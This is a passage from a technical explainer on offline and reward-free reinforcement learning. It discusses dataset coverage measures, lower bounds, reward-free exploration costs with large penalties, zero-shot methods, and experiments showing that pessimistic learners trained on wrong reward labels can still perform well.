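$$\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,g(s')=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,g(s'),$$

which is linear in φ whatever the reward. Few real environments are known to have this structure.

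Adding even one function to the class can break completeness, because the class must then contain that function's update too. When the reward is zero, for instance, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding almost any other function makes it incomplete. In supervised learning, by contrast, a larger class never makes the best available approximation worse.

### Coverage measured by prediction error

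A function class also allows a more exact measure of coverage. The *Bellman error* of f for a policy π is f − T^πf, where T^π is the Bellman update with π choosing the next action. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define coverage by how much larger this error can be on the policy's own states and actions than on the data:

$$\mathcal C^{\pi}_{r}=\max_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^{\pi}}\bigl[(f-\mathcal T^{\pi}_{r}f)^{2}\bigr]}{\mathbb E_{\mu}\bigl[(f-\mathcal T^{\pi}_{r}f)^{2}\bigr]}.$$

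This ratio never exceeds the concentrability coefficient for the same policy. It is small when any candidate that is wrong on the policy's states is also clearly wrong on the data, even if the two sets of states barely overlap.

Unlike the concentrability coefficient, the ratio can change with the reward even when the policy is fixed. Suppose 99 percent of the trips in a log use the high street and 1 percent use the canal path, and the firm wants to evaluate a policy that always takes the canal path. The class contains three candidates for the routes' scores.

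| Candidate (high street, canal) | Error if the truth is (1, 1) | Error if the truth is (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | None | High street only |
| (0, 0) | Both routes | Canal only |
| (0, 1) | High street only | None |

If both routes score 1 under the old objective, the only candidate that is wrong about the canal is also wrong about the high street, so the many high-street records rule it out and the coefficient is 1. If the high street scores 0 and the canal scores 1 under the new objective, only the canal records can rule out the candidate (0, 0), and the coefficient is 100. The data, the class and the policy are the same in both cases, and so is the concentrability coefficient, at 100.

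Xie and colleagues prove that the earlier guarantee for pessimistic learners also holds when this ratio replaces C^π. The proof requires approximate completeness and a function class that contains a good approximation to every candidate policy's value function. They also show that poor coverage of a region does no harm if all the value functions that still fit the data have the same Bellman errors there. If the log comes from one of the candidate policies, the learned policy is also guaranteed to perform nearly as well as the behaviour policy on the new objective.

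The learner in the main theorem is too slow for large problems because it has to examine every policy. A practical version has a weaker general guarantee, under which halving the error takes about 32 times as much data rather than four times.

For a linear class, a company can at least check from its log whether Σ covers every feature direction. If it does, and the class is also realizable and complete, the guarantee of Xie and colleagues holds. Without completeness, good feature coverage may not be enough to identify the best policy, even with infinite data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe a 2020 example of this with only two states.

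### Records that make learning harder

Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that realizability and all-policy coverage are not enough. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning: Fundamental Barriers for Value Function Approximation*. In their hard problems, the all-policy coefficient is at most 16, and the class contains just two functions, one of which is the true value function of every policy. But the number of records any learner needs still grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

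Their example, simplified here by leaving out discounting, has two actions. Action 1 has a known payoff of 3/8. Action 2 leads to a random member of a hidden group of intermediate states, each of which gives a payoff of 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The log also includes the remaining intermediate states, which no policy can reach. They lead either to an outcome Z, whose payoff the log does not record, or to nothing.

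| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that action 2 can reach | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of a payoff from a reachable state | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of Z from an unreachable state | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of all intermediate records that lead to a payoff | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of all intermediate records that lead to Z | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better action | 1 | 2 |

The overall frequencies are identical, so they cannot show which action is better. A record of action 2 reveals one reachable state, but there are a million intermediate states, so only a large log is likely to contain an onward record from that same state. If the log contained only reachable states, the payoff rate would be 1/4 or 1/2, and a hundred records would usually be enough to show which action is better.

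Foster and colleagues call this problem *over-coverage*. Every record is accurate, but the records of unreachable states make the useful ones hard to identify. The problem also depends on the objective. If only the outcome of action 1 earned a reward, action 1 would be best in both worlds, and the same log would be adequate.

A company could create this kind of mixture by adding simulated states that its vehicles can never reach, but Foster and colleagues prove a similar result for data that come entirely from real policies. In that case, the log gives a lot of weight to states that are reachable but rare at the relevant point in an episode. The number of records must grow either with a power of the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

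### Knowing the values but not the right action

Completeness is enough to make learning possible when the data cover every policy. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that completeness is not enough in general when the data cover only the best policy and the class is realizable only for the optimal value function, Q\*.

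In the example, a first choice between u and v leads to one of two large groups of intermediate states, and from there to a final state A or B. The better first action leads to B and earns a reward with probability 1/2 + Δ, while the other leads to A and earns one with probability 1/2. At B, action z gives a reward of 1. At A, z gives 0, one of the actions x and y gives 1, and the other gives −2. The behaviour policy tried u and v equally often but always chose z at the end, so its data cover the best policy with a coefficient of 2.

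A learner that knew everything could earn 1 from either final state, so Q\* differs between u and v only by Δ. The actual learner has never seen x or y and cannot risk the −2. It has to choose z, which makes reaching B instead of A worth a whole extra point. The class doesn't help, because it gives every intermediate state the same value. If the learner guesses between u and v, it loses about half a point on average. To come within ε of the best policy, it needs at least on the order of

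$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\min\left\{\sqrt{S},\,\frac{1}{\Delta^{2}}\right\}$$

records, where S is the number of states. The class contains only four functions.

This is consistent with the guarantee of Xie and colleagues, because their guarantee requires the class to represent the values of non-optimal policies too. Here, a cautious policy that always ends with z has a value of 0 from some intermediate states and 1 from others, and a class that represented every way of dividing the states into these two groups would be enormous.

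The combination that fails in general works for linear classes, a result Liu and colleagues attribute to Golowich and Moitra's *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Inherent Bellman error measures how far the Bellman update of a function in the class can be from the closest function in the class.

For more general classes, Liu and colleagues divide the learner's loss into the error in its value estimates and the difficulty of choosing a policy when several value functions remain plausible. The estimation error can be controlled by completeness or by a second class that contains the ratio of the best policy's occupancy to the data's frequency. Controlling the difficulty of choosing requires a separate condition, such as a minimum gap between the best and second-best actions in every state. This gap depends on the reward. For example, a street that is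 clearly the fastest may be only slightly safer than the next safest. In the example above, reducing Δ tenfold can raise the number of records needed by up to a hundredfold.

Better decision rules also help. Suppose two value functions fit the data, one scoring three actions at 1, 0 and 0.99 and the other scoring them at 0, 1 and 0.99. A common form of pessimism chooses the value function with the lowest predicted optimum and takes its best action, which could lose a full point if the other function is correct. Liu and colleagues' method chooses the third action, which loses only 0.01 in either case.

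Adding a penalty to the objective for departing from a reference policy also makes the choice easier. Liu and colleagues show that the number of records needed then grows as 1/ε², whereas the previous bound grew as 1/ε⁴. They also give the first such analysis of conservative Q-learning, a widely used pessimistic method, that goes beyond small tables of states. However, they measure the loss on the penalized objective, while the earlier work measured it on the original reward. A company that adds the penalty to get the faster rate is therefore guaranteed a nearly optimal policy for the penalized objective, which may not be the best policy for its original safety objective.

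## Collecting data to serve any later objective

The results so far concern existing logs. A company that has yet to collect its data can aim for broad coverage before anyone has written an objective. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) study a learner that explores an environment without receiving any reward. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function and has to find a nearly optimal policy from its records alone. They prove that one dataset can be enough for every reward function at once, even one that an adversary chose after seeing the data. This is the strongest case for saying that a dataset's adequacy need not depend on the objective. However, the proof assumes a limit on the size of the rewards, which matters a great deal when a new objective includes very large penalties.

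### How reward-free exploration works

The method applies to environments with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where S is small enough to list every state. It has four steps.

1. For each state s and step h, invent a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 for everything else. A policy's value under this reward is its probability of being in s at that step, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm will learn to reach s. Keep all the policies that the algorithm tried, and change them so that they choose a random action in s at step h.
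2. Pool the policies for all states and steps. Repeatedly draw one at random, run it for an episode and record the result.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. When a reward function arrives, compute a nearly optimal policy for it in the estimated environment, for example by value iteration.

Some states are hard to reach under any policy. Jin and colleagues call a state *δ-significant* at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. Let P^π_h(s,a) be the probability that policy π takes action a in state s at step h, and let μ_h(s,a) be the same probability for the pool. With enough episodes in the first step, the data satisfy

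$$\frac{P^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\le 2SAH$$

for every policy, every action and every δ-significant state. The left-hand side is the ratio in the all-policy concentrability coefficient.

Each factor in the bound comes from part of the procedure. The policies trained to reach a state do so, on average, at least half as often as the best possible policy would, which gives the factor of 2. Choosing actions at random gives the A, and mixing the policies for all states and steps gives the SH. With 10 states, 3 actions and 12 steps, the bound is 720. If some policy would take a certain action in a significant state at a given step in 7.2 percent of episodes, then the pool takes that action in the same state and step in at least 0.01 percent of episodes.

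In the earlier tree with 1,048,576 endpoints, S counts every endpoint, so the bound is enormous.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, give a shorter explanation of why a single policy's data can cover all other policies. Suppose every pair of state and action is reachable, and choose the policy whose probabilities μ\* make the sum of log μ_h(s,a) over all pairs and steps as large as possible. Moving a little weight from μ\* to another policy π cannot increase this sum, so its derivative in that direction is at most zero. Rearranging gives

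$$\sum_{s,a,h}\frac{P^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{\mu^{*}_h(s,a)}\le SAH\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The logarithm produces this result because it penalizes any pair that almost never appears in the data. Finding μ\* exactly would require knowing the transition probabilities in advance, so Ridel and Cohen's algorithm uses a sequence of invented rewards to approximate it, except at some hard-to-reach states.

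### The price of not knowing the reward

In an environment with S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues' method needs about S²A/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy for every reward, ignoring logarithms and powers of the episode length H. When the reward is known in advance, about SA/ε² episodes are enough. With 500 states, preparing for every reward therefore takes roughly 500 times as much data.

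They also prove that no method can avoid the extra factor of S. Their proof builds on a junction where each action leads to one of many streets with nearly equal probabilities. If the reward is known, the learner only has to estimate one number for each action, its expected reward. If any reward may follow, it has to estimate the whole list of probabilities, because an error in any part of the list will matter under some reward function. The proof puts many such junctions at the end of a tree and uses rewards that force the learner to estimate the probabilities accurately at each one.

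Jin and colleagues' bound on the number of episodes grows as H⁵, where H is the horizon, and by 2021 other researchers had reduced this to H³. Ridel and Cohen prove that H³ is the best possible when transition probabilities can differ from step to step. They also study the case where the later reward comes from a class whose size is at most polynomial in S, A and H.

| What the collector knows about the later reward | Episodes needed, ignoring logarithms |
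|---|---|
| The exact reward | H³SA/ε² |
| That it comes from a limited class | H³SA/ε² |
| Only that it lies between 0 and 1 at each step | H³S²A/ε² |

The second row holds once ε is small enough. Ridel and Cohen use the same exploration procedure for the second and third rows and change only the number of episodes, which depends on the size of the class. So the extra factor of S comes from requiring the guarantee to cover all rewards simultaneously. A company that can list a few thousand possible safety objectives before collecting data may not need those extra episodes.

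Without such a list, the alternative to reward-free exploration is to collect new data whenever the objective changes. Steier estimates that reward-free exploration requires less data in total once the number of objectives exceeds roughly the number of states. In the environment with 500 states, a company that expects to revise its objective twice would do better to explore again each time, if it is still able to collect data.

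Collecting data without a reward still involves choosing what to cover. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) describes a family of coverage goals, including maximizing the entropy of the visited states, covering a weighted average of state-action pairs and covering the worst case. These goals can require different amounts of data. Jin and colleagues calculate that an existing entropy-maximizing method would achieve their kind of coverage with a number of episodes proportional to S⁵, where S is the number of states, though they do not rule out that a better analysis could lower this number.

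### Costs larger than one

The guarantee assumes that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and it ignores states that no policy reaches with probability of at least δ = ε/(2SH²). To see how these conditions are connected, consider the error in the estimated value of any policy. Jin and colleagues show that, with high probability, it is at most

$$k\sqrt{\frac{H^{5}S^{2}A}{N}}+H^{2}S\delta,$$

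where N is the number of recorded episodes and k contains constants and logarithms. The first term comes from estimating transitions out of significant states. The second comes from the other states. At each of H steps there are at most S of them, a policy reaches each with probability below δ, and an error there can change the rest of the episode's reward by at most H. Choosing δ = ε/(2SH²) makes this term ε/2.

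Now suppose that the new objective includes a cost that can be as large as M at a single step. Every value can be M times as large, so both terms are multiplied by M. Keeping the total error at ε then requires

$$\delta_M=\frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^{2}M},\qquad N_M\propto\frac{H^{5}S^{2}A\,M^{2}}{\varepsilon^{2}}.$$

The same result follows from dividing the objective by M so that it fits the original range. An error of ε in the original units becomes ε/M. The threshold is proportional to the tolerance and the number of episodes to its inverse square, so the threshold shrinks by a factor of M and the number of episodes grows by a factor of M². If the dataset has already been collected, the bound on the loss grows by a factor of M instead. Jin and colleagues guarantee a policy within 3ε of the best for rewards up to 1, so for costs up to M, the guarantee from the same data is only a policy within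 3Mε of the best.

Jin and colleagues illustrate significance with a five-state environment in which one state can be reached only from the starting state, with a probability of at most one in a million. Suppose this state is a collision, episodes have two steps and the tolerance is 0.01. The table shows whether the state is significant at different collision penalties.

| Collision cost M | Threshold δ | Significant? | Expected cost of the risky action | Episodes relative to M = 1 |
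|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00025 | No | 0.000001 | 1 |
| 250 | 0.000001 | Yes, just | 0.00025 | 62,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.000000025 | Yes | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000000025 | Yes | 1 | 1 trillion |

Ignoring the collision is harmless if the penalty for it is 1, but can lead to the wrong decision if the penalty is 1,000,000. If the data contain 100,000 tries of the risky action, there is a 90 percent chance that none ended in a collision. In that case, the learner will estimate the probability of a collision as zero. If the risky action otherwise earns 0.1 more than the safe one, the learner will choose it and lose 0.9 per episode on average.

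The threshold is conservative. The state becomes significant when the collision penalty reaches 250, but the loss from ignoring it cannot exceed the tolerance until the penalty reaches 10,000. The gap exists because the proof divides the permitted error among all the states and steps that the learner might ignore.

The factor of M² is also a worst case. A dataset that must serve every objective with costs up to M cannot avoid it, since the lower bound rescales in the same way, but a particular objective may need much less data. Zhang, Du and Ji discuss a similar rescaling in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Many earlier results limit the reward at each step to 1/H, which excludes a game where the whole reward of 1 comes at the end. Rescaling those results to cover such a game multiplies the number of episodes by H², which Zhang and colleagues call highly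 suboptimal. Their method requires only that the total reward of an episode is at most 1, and it needs about S²A/ε² episodes, a number that grows only logarithmically with H. For a collision that can happen at most once per episode, this approach could remove the powers of H but would leave the factor of M².

The first step of reward-free exploration also poses a practical difficulty. It trains a policy to reach each state as often as possible, so if one state is a collision, the learner will be trained to collide. This may be acceptable in a simulator, but a courier firm could not do it with real riders.

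### When there are too many states to list

A bound that grows with S² is useless for a robot with a camera, because the number of possible images is so large. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives a bound that depends on the number of features, d, instead of the number of states. In a linear Markov decision process, their algorithm needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes to prepare for every reward that is linear in the features. It rewards itself for visiting feature combinations it is still uncertain about. It measures this uncertainty by √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ plays the same role as the matrix Σ in the courier example. Once it has collected enough data, no policy can encounter much uncertainty on average.

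The result assumes that the features describe the environment's transitions, as they do in a linear Markov decision process. Wang and colleagues also consider the weaker assumption that only the optimal value function is linear in the features. Reward-free exploration can then take exponentially many episodes, even in a deterministic environment. Under the same assumption, a polynomial number is enough in a deterministic environment if the learner has a single known reward. Preparing for unknown objectives can therefore take exponentially more episodes than preparing for a known one. A polynomial number is also enough for unknown objectives if the learner has a simulator that it can start from any state, since it no longer has to find a way to reach that state.

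### Exploratory data for simulated robots

These guarantees don't cover deep learning systems, so experiments are needed to find out whether exploratory data can serve many objectives in practice. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots with a procedure called ExORL. An exploration algorithm collects data without a reward, a formula then labels the data with rewards for a chosen task, and an offline algorithm learns from the result.

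The team compared nine ways of collecting data. One took random actions, and the others pursued invented rewards for reaching states that a model predicted badly, covering more of the state space, or learning a varied set of skills. Each normally collected a million steps, or 1,000 episodes. The team then trained five algorithms on the labelled data: behavioural cloning, three offline methods that avoid or penalize unfamiliar actions, and TD3, an ordinary algorithm designed for learners that can keep collecting data. They repeated each experiment with 10 random seeds.

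The most direct test of this question used a two-legged robot called Walker. One dataset came from training a TD3 agent to stand, and the other from an exploration algorithm that received no task reward. The team labelled both datasets with rewards for standing, walking, running and flipping, then trained TD3 on each. Average performance across the four tasks was 106 percent higher with the exploratory data. Data collected while training on a single task generally worked well for that task but poorly for others.

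How poorly data collected for one task transferred to another depended on the two tasks. When the team added an exploration bonus to the task reward during collection, data from learning to stand became useful for walking. With Cheetah, another simulated robot, data collected with the same bonus while learning to run forwards were still poor for running backwards. Yarats and colleagues suggest this is because a robot has to stand before it can walk, while running forwards and backwards involve very different states.

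TD3 also consistently beat the specialized offline methods on exploratory data, although it has no protection against overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions. On data from a single task, the best method was a version of TD3 that stays close to the recorded behaviour. Yarats and colleagues suggest that diverse data contain enough alternatives to correct most overestimates. They add that staying close to exploratory behaviour means imitating actions that serve no particular task. A company that changes its data may therefore need to change its algorithm too.

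The team mixed task data with exploratory data while keeping the total at a million steps. On the new tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 percent exploratory data as with 100 percent. This is encouraging for a company that can still add to its log. However, the experiment covered only two pairs of tasks, and in both the robot could explore without doing any damage.

Exploration did not always work. On Cheetah's running task, performance remained well below the optimum, probably because the data contained too little fast running. On the Jaco robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration algorithms. Those algorithms sent the arm to unusual positions outside its workspace, where it earned little reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting point. Collecting more data generally helped, but on Walker's running task the gains began to level off by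 10 million steps, before performance reached the optimum.

### Policies trained before the reward arrives

ExORL trains a new policy for each reward, while more recent systems do most of the training before they receive a reward. In *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, as *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026) describes it, a system trains on a fixed dataset without rewards, then receives a small number of states labelled with a reward. It must produce a nearly optimal policy without updating what it has learned.

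A common approach is the *forward-backward representation*, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021. It relies on the fact that a policy's future visits do not depend on the reward. Let M^π(s,a,s′) be the expected discounted number of future visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following π. The value of the action is the sum of M^π(s,a,s′)r(s′) over all states s′. The system approximates M with two neural networks, F and B:

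$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s')\approx F(s,a,z)^{\top}B(s')\,\rho(s'),\qquad z=\sum_{s'}\rho(s')\,r(s')\,B(s'),$$

where ρ(s′) is the frequency of s′ in the data. The vector z summarizes the reward. Substituting it into the sum gives an estimated value of F(s,a,z)ᵀz, so the policy π_z chooses the action for which this is largest. A new reward requires only a new z, which the system can compute from labelled examples in moments.

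Such a system cannot detect a new cost that applies only in states missing from the data. Those states have ρ(s′) = 0 and contribute nothing to z, so z is zero, as it would be if there were no cost. The system can also miss a cost because the labelled sample is small. If a dangerous state makes up a millionth of the data, a sample of 10,000 states has only a 1 percent chance of including it.

Even perfect coverage does not make the method suitable for every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, some reward functions lead to arbitrarily large errors in the predicted values. Practical systems use far fewer. For example, *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues,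 2025) uses 50 for robots with continuously varying positions and speeds. The standard tests cannot show how much this matters for an unusual safety objective, because they use a few ordinary tasks such as standing and walking.

Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues used the ExORL datasets to compare zero-shot methods, and their results also show how much the scores depend on the data. The table gives the forward-backward method's scores for Walker, out of 1,000. The RND data came from an algorithm that seeks states where a model predicts badly, and the DIAYN data came from one that learns distinct skills.

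| Task | Full RND data | 100,000 steps of RND data | Full DIAYN data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 834 | 368 | 614 |
| Walk | 918 | 300 | 364 |
| Flip | 535 | 284 | 272 |
| Run | 357 | 104 | 103 |

Although neither method uses information about either task to collect data, using DIAYN instead of RND data lowers the score by about a quarter for standing and by 71 percent for running. The absolute scores are probably somewhat too high, because the team reported each method's best results during training, as measured on the test tasks.

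Better methods can make up for some of the missing data. BREEZE, developed by Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, discourages actions that the data do not support and uses more expressive networks. On the 100,000-step RND dataset, it raised the overall Walker score from 264 to 525, still well below the 693 it achieved with the full dataset.

Two papers from 2026 suggest that training for unknown rewards still depends on assumptions about what those rewards will be. Such training usually uses randomly generated reward functions. In *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) derived the training rewards from the dataset instead, which improved performance by an average of 20 percent. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) simplified the forward-backward method by having it predict only the behaviour policy's future visits, then improving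 on that policy once for each new reward. This raised average zero-shot performance by 24 percent. They acknowledge that the method may fall short when the best policy is more than one improvement step away from the recorded behaviour, as it could be if the data was logged for a very different objective.

Caution about unfamiliar actions is also needed again when the data are narrow. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) tested zero-shot methods on datasets with low coverage, and had to penalize departures from the recorded behaviour to prevent overestimated values. In *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026) instead show how to estimate the ratio behind the concentrability coefficient from predictions of future visits. Their system uses this estimate to correct for the mismatch whenever it receives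 a new task.

Researchers still lack an agreed way to tell in advance whether a dataset is good enough for unknown objectives. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that there is no unambiguous measure of dataset quality, and ranks exploration datasets by how well TD3 had performed with them on a maze. Such a ranking may not carry over to other problems. In Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues' results, the forward-backward method scored almost the same on Walker with data from two exploration algorithms, RND (661) and Proto (650). On a four-legged robot, it scored 671 with RND data but only 222 with Proto data.

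## When the dataset shapes behaviour more than the reward labels

Relabelling a log for a new objective only helps if the reward labels affect what the learner does. On some widely used datasets, the labels have surprisingly little effect. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained agents on deliberately wrong rewards, and many still did well at the original task.

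### Training on the wrong rewards

The team replaced the rewards in a dataset with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with their negatives, which reward the opposite of the intended behaviour. They then trained five offline algorithms on the altered data and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. ATAC and PSPI are pessimistic methods with proven guarantees. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) and conservative Q-learning (CQL) are popular in practice. The fifth, the decision transformer, predicts which action would follow if an episode reached a given total reward.

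The tests used 15 datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots called Hopper, Walker2d and Half-Cheetah have to run forwards. They also used 15 tasks from Meta-World, where a robot arm does things like opening a drawer. The team trained about 16,000 agents, including the runs for choosing settings. The table gives some of ATAC's scores, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy.

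| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

Imitation does not explain the result in the first row, because behavioural cloning scored only 53.3 on the same data. The Hopper stayed upright for an average of 457 steps in the data, but for nearly all of the 1,000 steps allowed after training with every reward set to zero.

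For each Meta-World task, the team recorded 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of it, then tested the learned policies on 50 new goals. On peg insertion, ATAC succeeded 82 percent of the time with the true reward and 92 percent with the negated one, while cloning succeeded 58 percent of the time. On drawer opening, however, ATAC's success rate fell from 72 percent with the true reward to 35 percent with zero rewards, and cloning beat both with 88 percent.

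Two design choices complicate the comparison. For most algorithms, the team tried up to four settings for each dataset and each kind of reward, and kept the setting with the best true score. A company without the true reward could not do this. The team also deleted the records of falls from the Hopper and Walker2d data when using wrong rewards, but kept them in the main comparison with true rewards. When a further test deleted the falls with true rewards too, ATAC's score on Hopper's medium data rose only from 84.8 to 88.1, but its score on data from random actions rose from 5.6 to 18.8. Zero rewards scored 22.6 on the random-action data, so the deletion accounts for most of their apparent advantage there.

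### The hidden constraint

Jiang and Xie describe pessimism as encouraging a policy to stay within the current data distribution. Li and colleagues make this precise. They call the state-action pairs that appear in the data its *support*, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

$$\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\tilde r}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^{\pi}_{c}=0,$$

where r̃ is the reward in the labels, right or wrong, and c is a cost of 1 for every pair outside the support. Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm. It follows from the pessimism, and "survival instinct" is the team's name for the resulting tendency to stay within the data over the long term.

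The argument has four steps.

1. The labels fix the reward only on the support. Many reward functions agree with them there and differ everywhere else.
2. A pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under all of these reward functions at once, provided that none falls below some limit. More pessimism lowers the limit.
3. One of these functions matches the labels on the support and gives a large penalty everywhere else.
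4. A policy that often left the support would do much worse under that function than one that stayed. The learned policy must therefore leave it rarely.

If reward labels lie between −1 and 1, their sum over an episode of H steps lies between −H and H. A penalty greater than 2H therefore makes any episode that leaves the data worse than any episode that stays within it.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid, where an agent has 20 steps to reach a key and should avoid lava. The true reward is 1 for first reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The dataset has 100 episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 in which the agent touches the lava and recording stops. Behaviour cloning copies the more common route and earns −1.19. A pessimistic form of value iteration earns 0.92, the best possible return, whether it is trained with the true rewards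 or any of the three wrong ones.

The most surprising result comes from the negated rewards, which give 1 for touching lava and −1 for reaching the key. The learner still chooses the key. The data contain no action after the lava, so the learner assigns that state a very low value, say −20, which makes the route to the lava worth about −19. The route to the key is worth −0.92, because those records continue to the end of the episode. These values leave out the small penalties for rare records.

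Cloning also takes only recorded actions, regardless of where they lead. The pessimistic learner's constraint applies to the whole rest of the episode, so the learner also avoids recorded actions that lead to states the dataset doesn't cover.

### When staying within the data is enough

Staying within the data produces good behaviour only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call this *positive data bias*. Let r be the true reward, and let Π(r̃) be the set of policies that approximately solve the hidden problem when the labels are r̃. Ignoring small error terms, the data have a positive bias of 1/ε if

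$$V^{\pi^{*}}_{r}-V^{\pi}_{r}\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every }\tilde r\text{ in a chosen class and every }\pi\in\Pi(\tilde r).$$

With a large positive bias, any labels in the class lead to a nearly optimal policy. By the main theorem, the learned policy then loses at most about ε, plus an error that shrinks with more data and more pessimism. So a pessimistic learner can succeed either because its labels are correct or because its data are positively biased. In both cases, the theory assumes that the data cover the best policy for the true objective.

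A dataset that contains only data from an optimal policy has infinite positive bias, because a learner can stay within the data only by acting optimally. This can fail if the data come from an expert who occasionally makes a terrible choice. Behaviour cloning would copy the mistake at the same low rate, but a pessimistic learner treats it like any other recorded action and, with bad enough reward labels, might choose it every time.

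Data from mediocre policies can also be positively biased. In the Hopper and Walker2d data, an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes usually have higher returns. Li and colleagues call this *length bias*. Suppose every recorded episode that reaches the time limit earns within 5 points of the best possible return. Then any policy that stays within the data until the time limit also earns within about 5 points of the best possible return. People create the same pattern when they intervene to prevent an accident and stop recording, as they might with a robot or a patient.

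The effect depends on how the data represent the end of an episode. If the Hopper data included the fallen robot as a state where it could remain, lying on the ground would count as staying within the data, so Li and colleagues deleted the falls. For Meta-World, they ended each episode when it succeeded and marked success as a state that lasts forever. In the original Meta-World, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not it succeeds, and they say such data generally have no positive bias.

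They estimate the bias of a dataset by training on all three wrong rewards and taking the worst result:

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^{*}}{\max\{\hat J^{*}-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}},J_{\text{negated}}),\,0\}}.$$

Each J is the true return of a policy trained on one of the wrong rewards, and Ĵ\* is an estimate of the best possible return. If Ĵ\* is set to a score of 100, ATAC's results give an estimate of about 12 for Hopper's medium data. For Hopper's expert data, the estimate is infinite because all three policies scored above 100.

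A low estimate is harder to interpret. For Hopper's random data it is only 1.2, although all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the unaltered dataset did. The estimate is low because the data contain little good behaviour. Each estimate also applies to only one objective, so a company that wants to know its log's bias for safety has to measure how safe the three policies are rather than how fast.

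### Data on which the reward mattered

ATAC needed the correct reward on several other datasets.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-Cheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |

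Half-Cheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so its data have no length bias. On the medium data, training with wrong rewards produced roughly the behaviour already in the dataset. The medium-expert data mix two levels of skill, and a policy can stay within the data while scoring anywhere from about 0 to nearly 100. Only the reward distinguishes the good policies from the bad ones, and without the true reward ATAC did worse than behaviour cloning. On Half-Cheetah's random data, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with all rewards set to zero and −5.4 with negated rewards.

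The medium-replay data come from many different policies, so they contain many ways to stay upright, some much faster than others. Training with wrong rewards still produced far better policies than cloning, but on Hopper it lowered ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points.

Deleting falls from the data is enough to explain some failures that could be mistaken for effects of the reward. On Walker2d's medium data, CQL's score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero rewards, but it also fell to 2.1 with the true reward once Li and colleagues had deleted the falls. They suggest that CQL's training becomes unstable without signals that an episode has ended.

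Broad data therefore improve the best policy that a correct reward can produce, but they also increase the harm that an incorrect reward can cause. The case for exploratory datasets leaves out this drawback. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) found something similar in scheduling. Training on random schedules worked well, but the advantage shrank or reversed when the records were incomplete or the reward did not match the final objective.

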